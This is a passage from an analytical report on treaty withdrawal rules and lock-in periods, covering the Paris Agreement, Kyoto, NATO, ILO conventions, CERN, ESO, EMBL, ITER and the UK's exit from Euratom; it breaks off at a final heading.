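A lock-in period prevents a state from giving notice of withdrawal until a set time has passed. Iran could give the three months' notice the NPT requires at any time, but the United States, which decided in 2017 to leave the Paris Agreement, had to wait more than two years before it could give valid notice.

### The two American exits from Paris

The United States was an original party to the Paris Agreement, which entered into force on 4 November 2016. On 1 June 2017 President Donald Trump announced that the country would leave, but Article 28 did not allow a party to give notice of withdrawal until three years after entry into force. The letter that his ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, sent on 4 August 2017 therefore had no legal effect. In the letter, reproduced in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2017), she promised formal notice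 "as soon as it is eligible to do so", unless the United States found suitable terms for staying.

The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2019. A spokesman for the United Nations (2019) confirmed that this was the first day it could do so. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after the election Trump lost and 77 days before his term ended. Joe Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, 20 January 2021. The agreement enters into force for a late joiner after thirty days, so the United States became a party again on 19 February, after 107 days outside.

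If the Paris Agreement had required only a notice period, the letter of August 2017 could have served as notice, and the United States would have left in August 2018. The lock-in therefore added 27 months of membership. If the agreement had entered into force twelve weeks later, the notice period would still have been running when Biden took office, and he could have revoked the notice.

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and a week later again gave notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. This time the withdrawal took effect after a year, on 27 January 2026. The depositary's notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), refers to Biden's acceptance of January 2021, which suggests that rejoining had started a new lock-in. A new lock-in would not have delayed the withdrawal, because three years from February 2021 had ended eleven months before Trump returned.

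The Paris Agreement's three-year lock-in restrains the next US president only if the country joins late in a presidential term. In January 2017 the lock-in had almost three years left, and it and the one-year notice period covered all but 77 days of Trump's first term. Biden rejoined on his first day in office, so the new lock-in ended during his own term. The lock-in would have to last almost four years to bind, even briefly, the successor of a president who rejoins that early.

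A party can also avoid the lock-in by leaving the Paris Agreement's parent treaty, the 1992 climate convention, because leaving the convention means leaving the agreement too. The convention has been in force since 1994, so its own lock-in had ended long before 2017. Under the wording of the two treaties, Trump could have given notice under the convention in June 2017 and been out of both a year later. He chose to leave only the Paris Agreement, so its lock-in still applied.

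### What the delay preserved

The United States remained a full member from 2017 to 2020. In December 2018 the parties adopted most of the agreement's detailed rules, which American negotiators had helped write.

The lock-in shortened the United States' absence from the Paris Agreement, but it contributed less to the easy return. The thirty-day rule would have applied after an absence of any length. American law also made the return easier. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2020) explains that the Obama administration had joined without specific approval from Congress. Biden could rejoin the same way.

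The Paris Agreement's lock-in period did not preserve American climate policy. In his June 2017 speech, Trump said that the United States was ceasing "all implementation" of the agreement, more than three years before it left. The other members could hold him to little, because each party must prepare and communicate a target but has no legal duty to achieve it. The American target was to cut emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025. After the United States gave notice of withdrawal in November 2019, 25 state governors reaffirmed their own climate commitments, which did not depend on the country's membership.

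The second US departure shows more clearly that a member may do little while it waits to leave. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) reports that the State Department closed its climate office and that the government withheld emissions data from the UN for the first time. At that point the United States had not given notice to leave the climate convention, which requires developed countries to submit such data every year. The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026) reports that the United States missed the annual climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, while it was still a party to the Paris Agreement.

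The delay does not secure any money either. The United States normally provides 22 per cent of the convention secretariat's budget, as Dawn reported when the second notice arrived, but Article 28 does not require a departing member to settle its contributions before leaving. Schonhardt (2026) reports in *So long, Paris* that the administration also cancelled aid during the notice year that was meant to help poorer countries cope with climate damage.

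### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Paris Agreement's three-year lock-in and one-year notice period also appear, in almost identical words, in the 1992 climate convention and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Bankes (2011), in *Why Canada should not withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol*, calls this a very common provision in environmental treaties and finds the same three years in a convention on persistent organic pollutants. The three climate treaties impose very different duties. The 1992 convention mostly covers general aims and reporting, Kyoto set binding caps on developed countries' emissions, and Paris lets each country choose its own target. If drafters had fitted the lock-in to these duties, they would probably have chosen three different periods, so the shared period is more likely the result of habit than design.

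Canada's departure from Kyoto shows what can go wrong when the lock-in period does not suit the treaty. Canada had promised to keep its emissions from 2008 to 2012 at 6 per cent below the 1990 level. According to Bankes, most reports projected that emissions would be well over 30 per cent above that level by the end of 2012. By 2011 it was too late to comply by cutting emissions, but Canada could still do so by buying carbon credits from other countries. The environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost at about $14 billion, Curry and McCarthy (2011) reported in the *Globe and Mail*.

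Canada instead gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011, effective 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the five-year period ended (United Nations, *Canada*, 2011). Two weeks before the notice, Bankes had explained that because the cap applied to the five-year total, there was a strong argument that no state could be in breach of it until the period was over. Canada would escape responsibility if it was no longer a party by then, which meant giving notice before the end of December 2011.

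The Canadian government also made this argument. *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), a note by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), quotes an April 2012 letter from Canada's chief climate negotiator. He wrote that Canada would no longer be a party "when compliance is assessed" and saw little value in further talks with the protocol's compliance committee.

The secretariat found it unclear how the exit legally affected Canada's duties for 2008 to 2012. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves keeps any obligation "created through the execution of the treaty" before its exit. The secretariat could not tell whether this phrase covers duties set out in the treaty's text or only those that arise from carrying it out. It asked whether Canada still owed Kyoto reports for its time as a member, and noted that the committee would have no legal recourse if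 Canada refused to submit a plan to correct any failure. In 2013 the members of the committee's enforcement branch could not agree even to consider the case. Dufour concludes in *Le retrait du Canada du Protocole de Kyoto* (2012) that Canada acted lawfully.

Canada stayed in the parent convention, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. It filed a report under that treaty five days after leaving the Kyoto Protocol and continued to submit its yearly emissions data.

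Kyoto entered into force on 16 February 2005, so Canada's lock-in ended in February 2008, about six weeks after the cap began to apply. Canada therefore had no cap to meet for almost all of the lock-in. With a one-year notice period, the lock-in would have had to last nearly seven years to keep Canada in until the last day of the five-year period, and longer to cover the assessment that followed.

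A longer lock-in would probably not have reduced Canada's emissions. The research institute IISD (2011) reported that Kent told parliament the decision to withdraw formalised what the government had been saying since 2006, that it would not implement the protocol. The penalty for staying in and missing the target was also weak. For every tonne above its limit, Canada would have lost 1.3 tonnes from its allowance in the next period. This would have applied only if Canada accepted a cap for that period, and Bankes expected it to ask for an easy one.

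Bankes still thought that Canada should stay and accept the criticism. He argued that a state which breaks its promise mainly harms its own reputation. Leaving just before the duty falls due, he argued, also makes other governments less willing to trade concessions with that state and makes it politically easier for them to leave treaties too. No other party has left the Kyoto Protocol, so the second fear has not come true there. His concern about concessions is more convincing, because other parties may have accepted their own caps in return for Canada's.

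### Leaving the 1992 convention

On 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would also leave the climate convention. The depositary received the notice on 27 February, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) states that the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026) calls the exit unprecedented.

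| American exit | Notice | Date of effect | Days left in the presidential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, first | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | 77 |
| Paris Agreement, second | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 1,089 |
| Climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | 693 |

Trump can revoke the notice until it takes effect, but no successor will be in office in time to do so.

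This exit will make it harder to return to the Paris Agreement, which is open only to parties to the convention. A future president would first have to rejoin the convention, which has a waiting period of ninety days for late joiners, compared with thirty for Paris. The domestic obstacle may be greater. The Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that the Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, and that Obama and Biden relied on that approval to justify joining Paris without another Senate vote. That justification will no longer apply once the United States leaves the convention. It is unsettled whether a president could rejoin the convention under the 1992 vote or would need two thirds of the Senate again.

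In November 2026, eighteen members of the U.S. House of Representatives went to the annual climate summit in Turkey to press for renewed cooperation. Their visit did not change the country's status under the Paris Agreement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026).

### Twenty years in NATO

Other treaties delay the first exit for much longer. Article 13 of the *North Atlantic Treaty* (1949), the founding treaty of the NATO military alliance, allows a party to leave only after the treaty has been in force for twenty years, and one year after giving notice of denunciation to the United States government. The treaty entered into force on 24 August 1949.

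The Paris Agreement forbids a party to give notice during the lock-in, whereas Article 13 of the North Atlantic Treaty says when a party may "cease to be a party". Article 13 could be read as allowing notice in the twentieth year, for an exit in August 1969, or as requiring a member to wait until August 1969 to give notice, for an exit in August 1970. No member has ever given notice, so nobody has had to settle which reading is correct.

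The twenty years ran from the treaty's own entry into force, as the lock-in at CERN did. Seventeen of NATO's 32 members joined after 1969, so the lock-in never applied to them. Any member, including the United States, can now leave one year after giving notice. PISM's *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law* (2026) judges an American exit unlikely but does not rule it out. It cites the length of the withdrawal procedure and the unresolved US constitutional dispute over ending treaties.

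In 1966, three years before the lock-in expired, President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated military commands, but France remained a party to the treaty. *Law and Peaceful Change in a Subsystem* (Stein and Carreau, 2017) is about this partial withdrawal. Article 13 restricted only ending membership, and de Gaulle could get much of what he wanted without doing that.

The Warsaw Pact, NATO's Soviet-led rival, also had a first term of twenty years under its 1955 treaty. Michaels (2024), in *An Indefinite Alliance?*, recounts that Albania had in practice left by 1961 and formally withdrew in 1968, after the pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia, although it should have waited until 1975. Hungary announced its departure in 1956 and stayed only because Soviet troops intervened and the country got new leaders. The two alliances therefore had very different records despite lock-ins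 of the same length, and the exit clause did not determine the outcome for either Albania or Hungary.

### Windows and fixed end dates

Conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, have lock-in periods that repeat. Under the standard clause, set out in the ILO's *Content of final provisions*, a state may denounce a convention once ten years have passed since the convention first came into force, and the denunciation takes effect a year after the ILO registers it. If the state does not denounce the convention within a year after the ten-year period ends, it remains bound for another ten years, after which a new one-year window opens.

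Suppose that a convention came into force on 1 January 2000. Governments could give notice of withdrawal during 2010 and again during 2020, and the third window will open in 2030. A government that decided to leave in December 2020 could leave in December 2021, but one that decided in January 2021 has to wait until 2030 to give notice and leaves in 2031. After the first window, the delay between deciding to leave and leaving ranges from one to ten years, and averages about five if the decision comes at a random time.

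Early labour conventions had a single lock-in period, usually of ten years, after which a state could leave at any time. According to an ILO document on the history of the clause, the organisation introduced repeated five-year periods in 1928 and lengthened them to ten years in 1933. It adds that the ILO's Governing Body regularly asks states for their reasons for denouncing conventions, although the clause does not require them to give any.

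The repeated periods restrict withdrawal in later years as well as early ones. They also create a deadline, which an ordinary notice period does not. A government that is unsure about a convention may prefer to leave while the window is open, because once it closes the government cannot give notice for another nine years.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Any party could give two years' notice to end it, but the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all five, so this report calls this termination rather than withdrawal. The rule suits an arms limit because none of the five would want to remain bound while a rival built freely, and each knew that leaving would release the others.

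Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the last date on which notice could still end the Washington Naval Treaty in 1936. Missing that date would have made very little difference, because later notice ended the treaty two years after it arrived. *Time* reported that week that the world had long expected the decision. The U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) expressed regret and pointed out that two years remained in which to negotiate.

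Those negotiations failed when Japan, which wanted a fleet as large as those of Britain and the United States, walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936. The two-year notice period did delay the building of new battleships. Japan laid the keel of the *Yamato*, which was far above the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons, in November 1937, ten months after the treaty ended. A battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide, so the naval powers could still rely on the limits after Japan gave notice. The members of the Paris Agreement could not rely on American climate policy in the same way.

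| Treaty | Earliest exit for a founding member | Start of the clock | Exit delay afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 31 December 1936 | None; the treaty names the date | Two years, and the treaty ends for everyone |
| North Atlantic Treaty (1949) | August 1969 or August 1970, depending on the reading | The treaty's entry into force | One year |
| ILO conventions, standard clause | Eleven years after entry into force | The convention's first entry into force | One to ten years |
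| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 16 February 2009 | Entry into force for each party | One year |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 4 November 2020 | Entry into force for each party | One year |

### Whether lock-ins make membership last

The first American exit from the Paris Agreement is the clearest case of a lock-in prolonging membership. The lock-in kept the United States in the agreement for 27 extra months, although its government had publicly decided to leave. The delay did not change the government's mind, and it gave notice on the first day it could. Japan also acted no later than the first useful date. A lock-in seems able to postpone a determined government's exit, but it prevents the exit only if that government loses power in time.

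Most members of these treaties have stayed without a lock-in, so something else must be keeping them in. The founding parties to the Paris Agreement have been free to leave on a year's notice since November 2019, but only the United States has done so. CFR's *The United States Exits Paris Agreement* lists the three other countries outside the agreement as Iran, Libya and Yemen, which had never joined. Argentina has stayed under Javier Milei, a political ally of Trump. No state has left NATO in the 57 years since its lock-in ended.

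A defender of lock-ins could answer that a treaty most needs protection in its early years, when it offers few benefits, and that by the time the lock-in ends its members may have built institutions they do not want to lose. NATO fits this account, since it had two decades of joint planning behind it when its lock-in ended in 1969. But fear of the Soviet Union could also have kept the members together from the start, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from the history of one alliance. Kyoto fits the account badly because its hardest duties came after the lock-in.

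There is little sign that a three-year lock-in discourages states from joining a treaty. The Paris Agreement entered into force less than eleven months after governments adopted it, and almost every country has joined. But its duties are light, so a state risked little by being locked in for a few years. The NATO negotiations are a better test because they involved a long lock-in on a heavy obligation. Britain and France had given their own 1947 alliance a term of fifty years, and they and their neighbours used the same term in a wider pact in 1948. According to Michaels, the Europeans wanted a long commitment from the United States too, partly to deter the Soviet Union. The Americans wanted a relatively short one because they thought the Senate would approve nothing else. The two sides settled on twenty years. The United States joined, so a count of members would show no deterrent effect,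 but its allies had to accept a much shorter lock-in to secure its membership.

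## Leaving a shared laboratory: CERN, ESO, EMBL and ITER

A state that leaves CERN cannot take back its share of a particle accelerator, so governments that build a research machine together have to decide who will pay for it, and who will own it, after a member leaves. The rules differ between the treaties behind CERN, ITER, the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile, and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), headquartered in Heidelberg.

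### The four exit clauses

All four treaties have a lock-in period, and withdrawal from each takes effect at the end of the financial year after the year of notice. ESO's treaty, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention establishing a European Organization for Astronomical Research in the Southern Hemisphere* (2003), locks each member in for ten years from the day it joins. The United Kingdom joined on 24 June 2002, so it could first give notice in June 2012 and leave at the end of 2013. The other three treaties each have a single lock-in for all members. CERN's lasted seven years from the treaty's entry into force. Europhysics News' *European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1973) describes EMBL's treaty as modelled on CERN's. Its text, in EMBL's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), sets a six-year lock-in. The ITER Agreement, which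 accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), has a ten-year lock-in.

| Laboratory | Lock-in | Notice goes to | Earliest exit for a founding member | Money owed after exit | Claim on assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Seven years from the treaty's entry into force, plus any minimum period for a programme | President of the CERN Council | End of 1962, on the present wording | No rule | No rule for a leaver |
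| ESO | Ten years from the member's own entry | Chairman of the ESO Council | End of 1975 | No rule | None, and no refund of contributions |
| EMBL | Six years from the treaty's entry into force, plus any minimum period for the programme | Swiss government | End of 1981 | No rule | No rule for a leaver |
| ITER | Ten years from the treaty's entry into force; the host may not leave | Director-General of the International Atomic Energy Agency | End of 2018 | Construction share, and decommissioning share if the machine is operating | No rule, but licences to inventions continue |

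Where a treaty has no rule on money, a departing member still owes the dues it ran up before it left, under the general law of treaties, but it does not share in later bills. If CERN closed, only the states that were members on that day would have to cover any deficit, and only they would share any surplus. A member that expected an expensive closure would therefore have a reason to leave first.

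The remaining members also have to replace the leaver's annual contribution or accept a smaller budget. If the leaver paid a fraction s of the budget, the others must raise their payments by a fraction s/(1 − s) to keep it level. A 2 per cent contribution is easy to replace, because the others pay only about 2 per cent more, but replacing a 12 per cent contribution raises their payments by nearly 14 per cent.

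### New lock-ins for new machines

CERN's seven-year lock-in ended in 1961, but a 1971 treaty revision lets the organisation create new ones. CERN divides its work into programmes, such as the construction and operation of a particular accelerator. Each member chooses which programmes to join but must take part in at least one basic programme. A two-thirds majority of the Council can set a minimum period of participation in a new programme and a limit on spending during that period. Once these are set, any participating state can veto a change to either. A member cannot leave CERN until every minimum period it has accepted has ended.

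This design is better than a lock-in counted from the treaty's entry into force. It binds members while they are paying for a machine, when a departure would hurt their partners most, and the spending limit protects the members that have agreed to stay. The Kyoto Protocol's lock-in, by contrast, ended just as its main duties began.

EMBL has a similar rule, but its Council must set the minimum period of participation unanimously. The treaty is less clear about what happens when that period ends. The Council must then agree a spending limit for a new period, but the text does not mention a new minimum period.

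### What a party owes when it leaves ITER

ITER has seven parties: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, which represents the European side. The agreement entered into force in October 2007, so every party except Euratom has been free to give notice of withdrawal since October 2017.

Under Article 26 of the ITER Agreement, withdrawal does not affect a party's contribution to the cost of construction. Parties contribute mostly in kind, by supplying components and staff, and pay the rest in cash. For example, a party with a construction share of 2 billion euros that leaves after delivering parts worth 1.5 billion still owes the remaining 0.5 billion. It saves only its share of the later running costs.

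Only a party that leaves while the reactor is operating also owes a share of the decommissioning cost. The rule makes sense because fusion reactions will make parts of the machine radioactive, and a party that left before they began would have had no part in that. But it gives a wavering party a reason to leave shortly before operation starts. Under the schedule ITER announced in 2024, research operation begins in 2034.

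Cost overruns are harder to deal with. Giles (2004), in *Nature*, gave the construction cost as €4.7 billion, and estimates have since risen to several times that. The agreement does not specify whether a departing party owes the amount fixed when it left or a share of the final cost. The first reading is more convincing, because Article 26 preserves obligations that arose before withdrawal, and the ITER Council can update the contributions only by a unanimous vote, in which a former party cannot take part. The remaining parties would probably argue for the second. Article 26 leaves the "details of withdrawal" for the ITER Organization to document in consultation with the departing party, so the two sides would have to negotiate.

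ITER has the largest exit bill of the four, but no court could order a former party to pay it if the parties failed to agree. The European Commission's text of the ITER agreement provides for consultation and mediation, and for arbitration only if both sides accept it. The other three have stronger means of collecting payment, because disputes between members of CERN or EMBL can go to the International Court of Justice, and those between ESO's members to the Permanent Court of Arbitration.

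The licences that the parties have granted one another remain in force after a party withdraws, so the departing party can go on using the others' inventions in its public fusion research, and they can go on using its inventions.

### Why the host may not leave

Article 26 allows any party "other than the Host Party", Euratom, to withdraw. The other parties depend on Euratom far more than on one another. It must provide the land free of charge and bring water and up to 500 megawatts of electricity to the site. It also pays five elevenths of the construction cost, about 45 per cent. If it could leave without owing anything, the other six parties would have to pay 83 per cent more to finish a reactor they could not move.

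Hosting ITER was also desirable. In 2004 France and Japan had been deadlocked over the site for more than a year, and Giles reported that the European Union was considering building ITER without Japan, South Korea and the United States. It was reasonable for the host to give up the right to leave in exchange for winning the site. The bar on leaving is temporary, since the agreement runs for 35 years and the parties can extend it by at most ten. They can also end it early if all of them agree.

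ITER's bar on withdrawal by the host applies to Euratom and not to France, which is not a party to the agreement. European countries take part through Euratom, so the United Kingdom's departure from Euratom put its participation in ITER in question. CERN and EMBL have no similar bar, so Switzerland could leave CERN, and Germany could leave EMBL, on the same terms as any other member.

ITER's lock-in period prevented parties from withdrawing but did not guarantee their contributions. In December 2007, two months after the agreement entered into force, the US Congress cut that year's contribution from the $160 million requested to about $11 million. The United States remained a party but paid far less than its partners expected that year. Senate committees tried several times in the 2010s to end US funding. No party is known to have given notice of withdrawal since the lock-in ended.

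### Yugoslavia, Spain and Austria at CERN

Yugoslavia was a founding member of CERN and the first to leave, mainly because of the cost. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Convention for the establishment of a European Organisation for Nuclear Research*) dates Yugoslavia's notice of withdrawal to 29 September 1961, seven years to the day after the treaty entered into force. Like the United States in the Paris Agreement, Yugoslavia seems to have given notice as soon as the lock-in allowed. It had joined in February 1955, a few months after the others, so a ten-year lock-in like ESO's would have prevented it from giving notice until 1965.

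Yugoslavia's membership of CERN ended on 31 December 1961, three months after it gave notice. Under the clause's present wording, it would have ended a year later. The clause may have been different before the 1971 revision, or the other members may have allowed Yugoslavia to leave early.

Spain joined CERN in 1961, left at the end of the 1960s and returned on 15 November 1983. Cost was again the main reason for leaving, and Spain then had few particle physicists who could use the accelerators. CERN's original lock-in ended the year Spain joined, so it did little to prevent it from leaving. Under ESO's lock-in, Spain could not have given notice until 1971.

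A state that wants to rejoin CERN needs the consent of every member. Like any late joiner, it must also make a special contribution towards machines that the other members have already paid for. The Paris Agreement sets neither condition, so a later government can reverse a withdrawal from it more easily than one from CERN. Yugoslavia never rejoined CERN, but Serbia joined in 2019, and Slovenia passed a law in 2025 to ratify the CERN convention.

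In early May 2009 Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would withdraw from CERN at the end of 2010. Austria provided about 2 per cent of CERN's budget, or some €20 million a year. This took up about 70 per cent of the money Austria had set aside for membership of international research bodies, and Hahn wanted to spend the €20 million on other projects. Physicists protested, and on 18 May Chancellor Werner Faymann announced that Austria would stay.

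Overheid.nl lists no notice of withdrawal from Austria, so the legal process never began. The notice rule may have helped the protesters. A notice sent in December 2009 would have ended Austria's membership on the same day as one sent in May, so Hahn had no reason to hurry, and his opponents had time to organise before Austria was formally committed.

### Italy's notice to EMBL

Italy went further at EMBL. According to Giles, it threatened in the early 1990s to pull out unless the laboratory created facilities in Italy, and EMBL complied. Overheid.nl's *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* shows that Italy gave formal notice on 29 December 1993, to take effect on 31 December 1994. If it had waited until 1 January, it would have had to remain a member and keep paying for another year.

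In 1994 EMBL committed itself to a mouse biology programme with four research groups at Monterotondo, near Rome. EMBL and Italy signed the formal agreement for the site only in 1999. Italy is still a member, and the Dutch database has no record of it rejoining, so it presumably revoked its notice of withdrawal before the year ran out. The notice period led to a bargain here because EMBL needed Italy's money and could offer it a laboratory in return.

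One Italian scientist who had campaigned for the site later called the result a "pyrrhic victory". In his essay *Bioscience in Europe, which role for Italy?*, published by Science in the net, he complains that Italy pays 12 per cent of EMBL's budget, while the Italian site is about a tenth of the size of the German and British sites and has never had an Italian director. He is hardly neutral, since he wants more money for Italian research, but his complaint shows that a concession won under threat of withdrawal may not settle the dispute.

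### CERN's break with Russia

Russia had observer status at CERN but was never a member, and hundreds of scientists from Russian institutes worked on experiments there under a cooperation agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's Council suspended the observer status and later decided not to renew the agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. Because CERN ended the relationship, this does not count as a withdrawal or as evidence about CERN's exit clause.

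At CERN and EMBL, a vote of two thirds of all members can expel a member that fails to meet its obligations. At ESO, the other members must first warn a member in breach and then decide unanimously to continue without it. The ITER Agreement has no expulsion clause, and Russia has remained a party throughout the war in Ukraine.

### Why so few members have left

Yugoslavia and Spain are the only members known to have left any of the four laboratories, and Spain later rejoined. The exit clauses are a poor explanation for why so few have left. Since 1961, CERN's members have generally been able to leave within two years, subject to any minimum period for a programme, and most have had decades to do so. At most, the original lock-in delayed Yugoslavia's departure.

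The money that members have already invested is a better explanation, although logically it should not matter, because a state does not get it back whether it leaves or stays. ESO's treaty makes this explicit for states that leave. Governments and scientists do not always reason this way. The Italian essay in Science in the net rejects a unilateral exit from EMBL partly because Italy would lose what it had already put in. A sounder version of the argument is that past payments have bought the use of a machine. Under the treaty text from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, no state may take part in ESO activities to which it has not contributed.

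Access for national scientists therefore probably matters more than past spending, an explanation that fits the cases at CERN well. Spain left when it had few physicists to object, and Austria stayed after its physicists protested. But leaving would not necessarily shut a country's researchers out, because scientists from non-member countries also work at CERN, including many from the United States.

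EMBL offers a partial test of this explanation, because its members can more easily do without it. François Jacob recalls in EMBL's *Twenty Years On* (1994) that its founders had no giant accelerator with which to persuade governments. Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom worried about the cost and feared that the laboratory would take money and staff from national ones. Yet EMBL has received only one notice of withdrawal, from Italy, and Italy did not leave. If members stayed only for a machine they could not build at home, EMBL should have lost some of them. Contact with foreign colleagues and training for young scientists may be enough to keep members, though one laboratory is not enough evidence to show this.

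The small annual cost also helps keep members from leaving, though Austria's case shows that this depends on whose budget it comes from. Twenty million euros is a tiny part of a national budget, but a science minister who has to find it from a small fund may see leaving as a large saving. The chancellor, who was responsible for the whole budget, had less to gain from leaving and more to lose from a public dispute.

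Industrial contracts give members a further reason to stay, and probably matter most at ITER. Each party supplies its components through its own domestic agency, so it can spend much of its contribution on its own companies. A government that left during construction would disappoint those companies and still owe its share of the construction costs. Nobody can tell which of these deterrents matters more. Once the reactor is running, most of the construction contracts will be over. A party that left then would save its share of the running costs but would have to pay for decommissioning.

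## The United Kingdom's departure from Euratom

The United Kingdom took part in ITER only through Euratom, which it joined on 1 January 1973. It left Euratom when it left the European Union, and had to replace the inspectors, trade agreements and research funding that Euratom had provided for nearly half a century.

### What Euratom did for the United Kingdom

The most urgent item was safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping that show that nobody has diverted civil nuclear material to weapons. Euratom did this work at British sites under a three-way agreement with the United Kingdom and the IAEA. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, so the country could legally have done without them, but its nuclear industry needed them. In *Brexit and Euratom* (2017), the lawyers Leech and Cowen pointed out that even the United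 Kingdom's own nuclear agreements with other countries were based on Euratom's safeguards applying in Britain. They warned that without adequate arrangements there would, in many cases, be no trade at all.

Euratom itself held other trade agreements, including those with the United States, Canada and Australia. American law normally requires a cooperation agreement, called a 123 agreement, before companies may export nuclear fuel or reactors to a country. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Status of US-UK 123 Agreement Regarding Nuclear Trade* (2019), the agreement with Euratom took the place of one with the United Kingdom. The think tank Policy Exchange cited an industry estimate that Britain had at least 50 nuclear agreements with other countries, over 30 of which depended to some degree on Euratom membership.

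Euratom also formally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use on its members' territory. The companies that held the material could use it without limit, so Euratom's ownership mattered mainly as a legal basis for control. Ownership of the material in the United Kingdom still had to be transferred when the country left.

Finally, Euratom helped to fund research at the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion machine at Culham in Oxfordshire that supported more than 500 skilled jobs. Euratom also gave British companies and scientists access to ITER.

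### One exit clause for two organisations

Euratom's founding treaty had no exit clause until the Treaty of Lisbon added Article 106a, which applies many EU treaty provisions to Euratom. One of them is Article 50, with its two-year notice period. The drafters did not say whether a state could use Article 50 to leave the EU and stay in Euratom, or the reverse.

In *The UK Brexits Euratom*, Peers (2017) argued that a state could not leave the EU and stay in Euratom. Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty applies the EU's rules on the European Parliament, the Commission, the Council and the EU courts to Euratom. A state that stayed in Euratom alone would therefore still elect members of the European Parliament and appoint a commissioner and judges, and Peers found it hard to believe that the drafters had intended this.

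Leech and Cowen read the same article the other way. It replaces references to the EU with references to Euratom, so in their view Article 50 describes a "similar but separate" procedure for leaving Euratom, and notice to the EU would have no effect on Euratom membership. They also had a tactical reason for keeping the two apart. Giving notice to Euratom immediately would turn a problem shared by all its members into one that Britain faced alone, with a deadline.

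The government replied that the EU and Euratom were "uniquely legally joined", as quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills' *The UK's relationship with Euratom*. It relied partly on a 2008 British statute under which references to the EU include Euratom. Leech and Cowen's *Brexit white paper confuses Euratom debate* rightly rejected this argument, since a rule for reading British statutes cannot settle what a European treaty means. In February 2017 the House of Commons nevertheless defeated, by 49 votes, an attempt to treat the Euratom exit separately. Galsworthy recalls that a Commons committee questioned the legal need to leave in May 2017, but Prime Minister Theresa May had already given notice.

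Theresa May's letter of 29 March 2017 gave notice for Euratom as well as the EU, citing Article 50 as applied by Article 106a, according to *BREXATOM* (2019). This is consistent with Leech and Cowen's view that Euratom needed its own notice, although the government may have included it only as a precaution. Peers has the stronger case on whether the United Kingdom could have stayed in Euratom permanently. Even if the law allowed it, the other members would have had to accept a former EU member in their parliament and courts, or amend the treaty to prevent it. No court has decided the question.

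Watt-Logic (2017) quotes the government's explanation that it had not given notice to leave Euratom out of any "fundamental critique of the way that it works". The United Kingdom thus left a treaty it was content with because it was leaving another. The Paris Agreement is tied to its parent treaty in the same way, but by an explicit clause.

### Building the replacements

Once the United Kingdom had given notice, its exit date was 29 March 2019. The government had to build a national safeguards system and sign new agreements with the IAEA and with its main suppliers. These tasks depended on one another, because suppliers wanted proof of safeguards and the IAEA needed a national authority that could report to it.

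The Commons business committee wanted Euratom to keep carrying out safeguards in Britain after exit, as The Independent reported. The government instead gave the job to its nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which had to hire inspectors and nuclear material accountants and build a computer system to track the material.

| Replacement | Steps taken | State of readiness in March 2019 | Start |
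|---|---|---|---|
| National safeguards system | Act of Parliament in 2018; regulations on 7 February 2019 | Able to meet international duties, but not yet up to Euratom's standard | 31 December 2020 |
| Two IAEA agreements | Signed on 7 June 2018 | Ratified by Parliament | 31 December 2020 |
| Cooperation agreements with the United States, Australia and Canada | Signed in 2018 | Approved on both sides, Canada last, on 27 February 2019 | End of the transition period |
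| Arrangement with Japan | Exchange of notes on 22 February 2019, adapting a 1998 agreement | Usable, with a permanent amendment still to come | End of the transition period |
| Nuclear terms of the Withdrawal Agreement | Negotiators settled them by June 2018 | Not in force, because Parliament had not approved the agreement | Mostly at the end of the transition period |
| UK–Euratom cooperation agreement | Signed on 30 December 2020 | Did not exist | Provisionally on 1 January 2021, fully on 1 May 2021 |

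Under the Withdrawal Agreement, Euratom's title to the nuclear material in the United Kingdom passed to the companies and bodies that already had the right to use it. The United Kingdom also bought the safeguards equipment that Euratom had installed there and accepted final responsibility for British spent fuel and radioactive waste in EU countries. Negotiators settled the Euratom articles well before the agreement as a whole. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Second quarterly report to Parliament on Euratom progress* (2018) records that they had agreed all of these articles by June 2018.

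### Whether two years were enough

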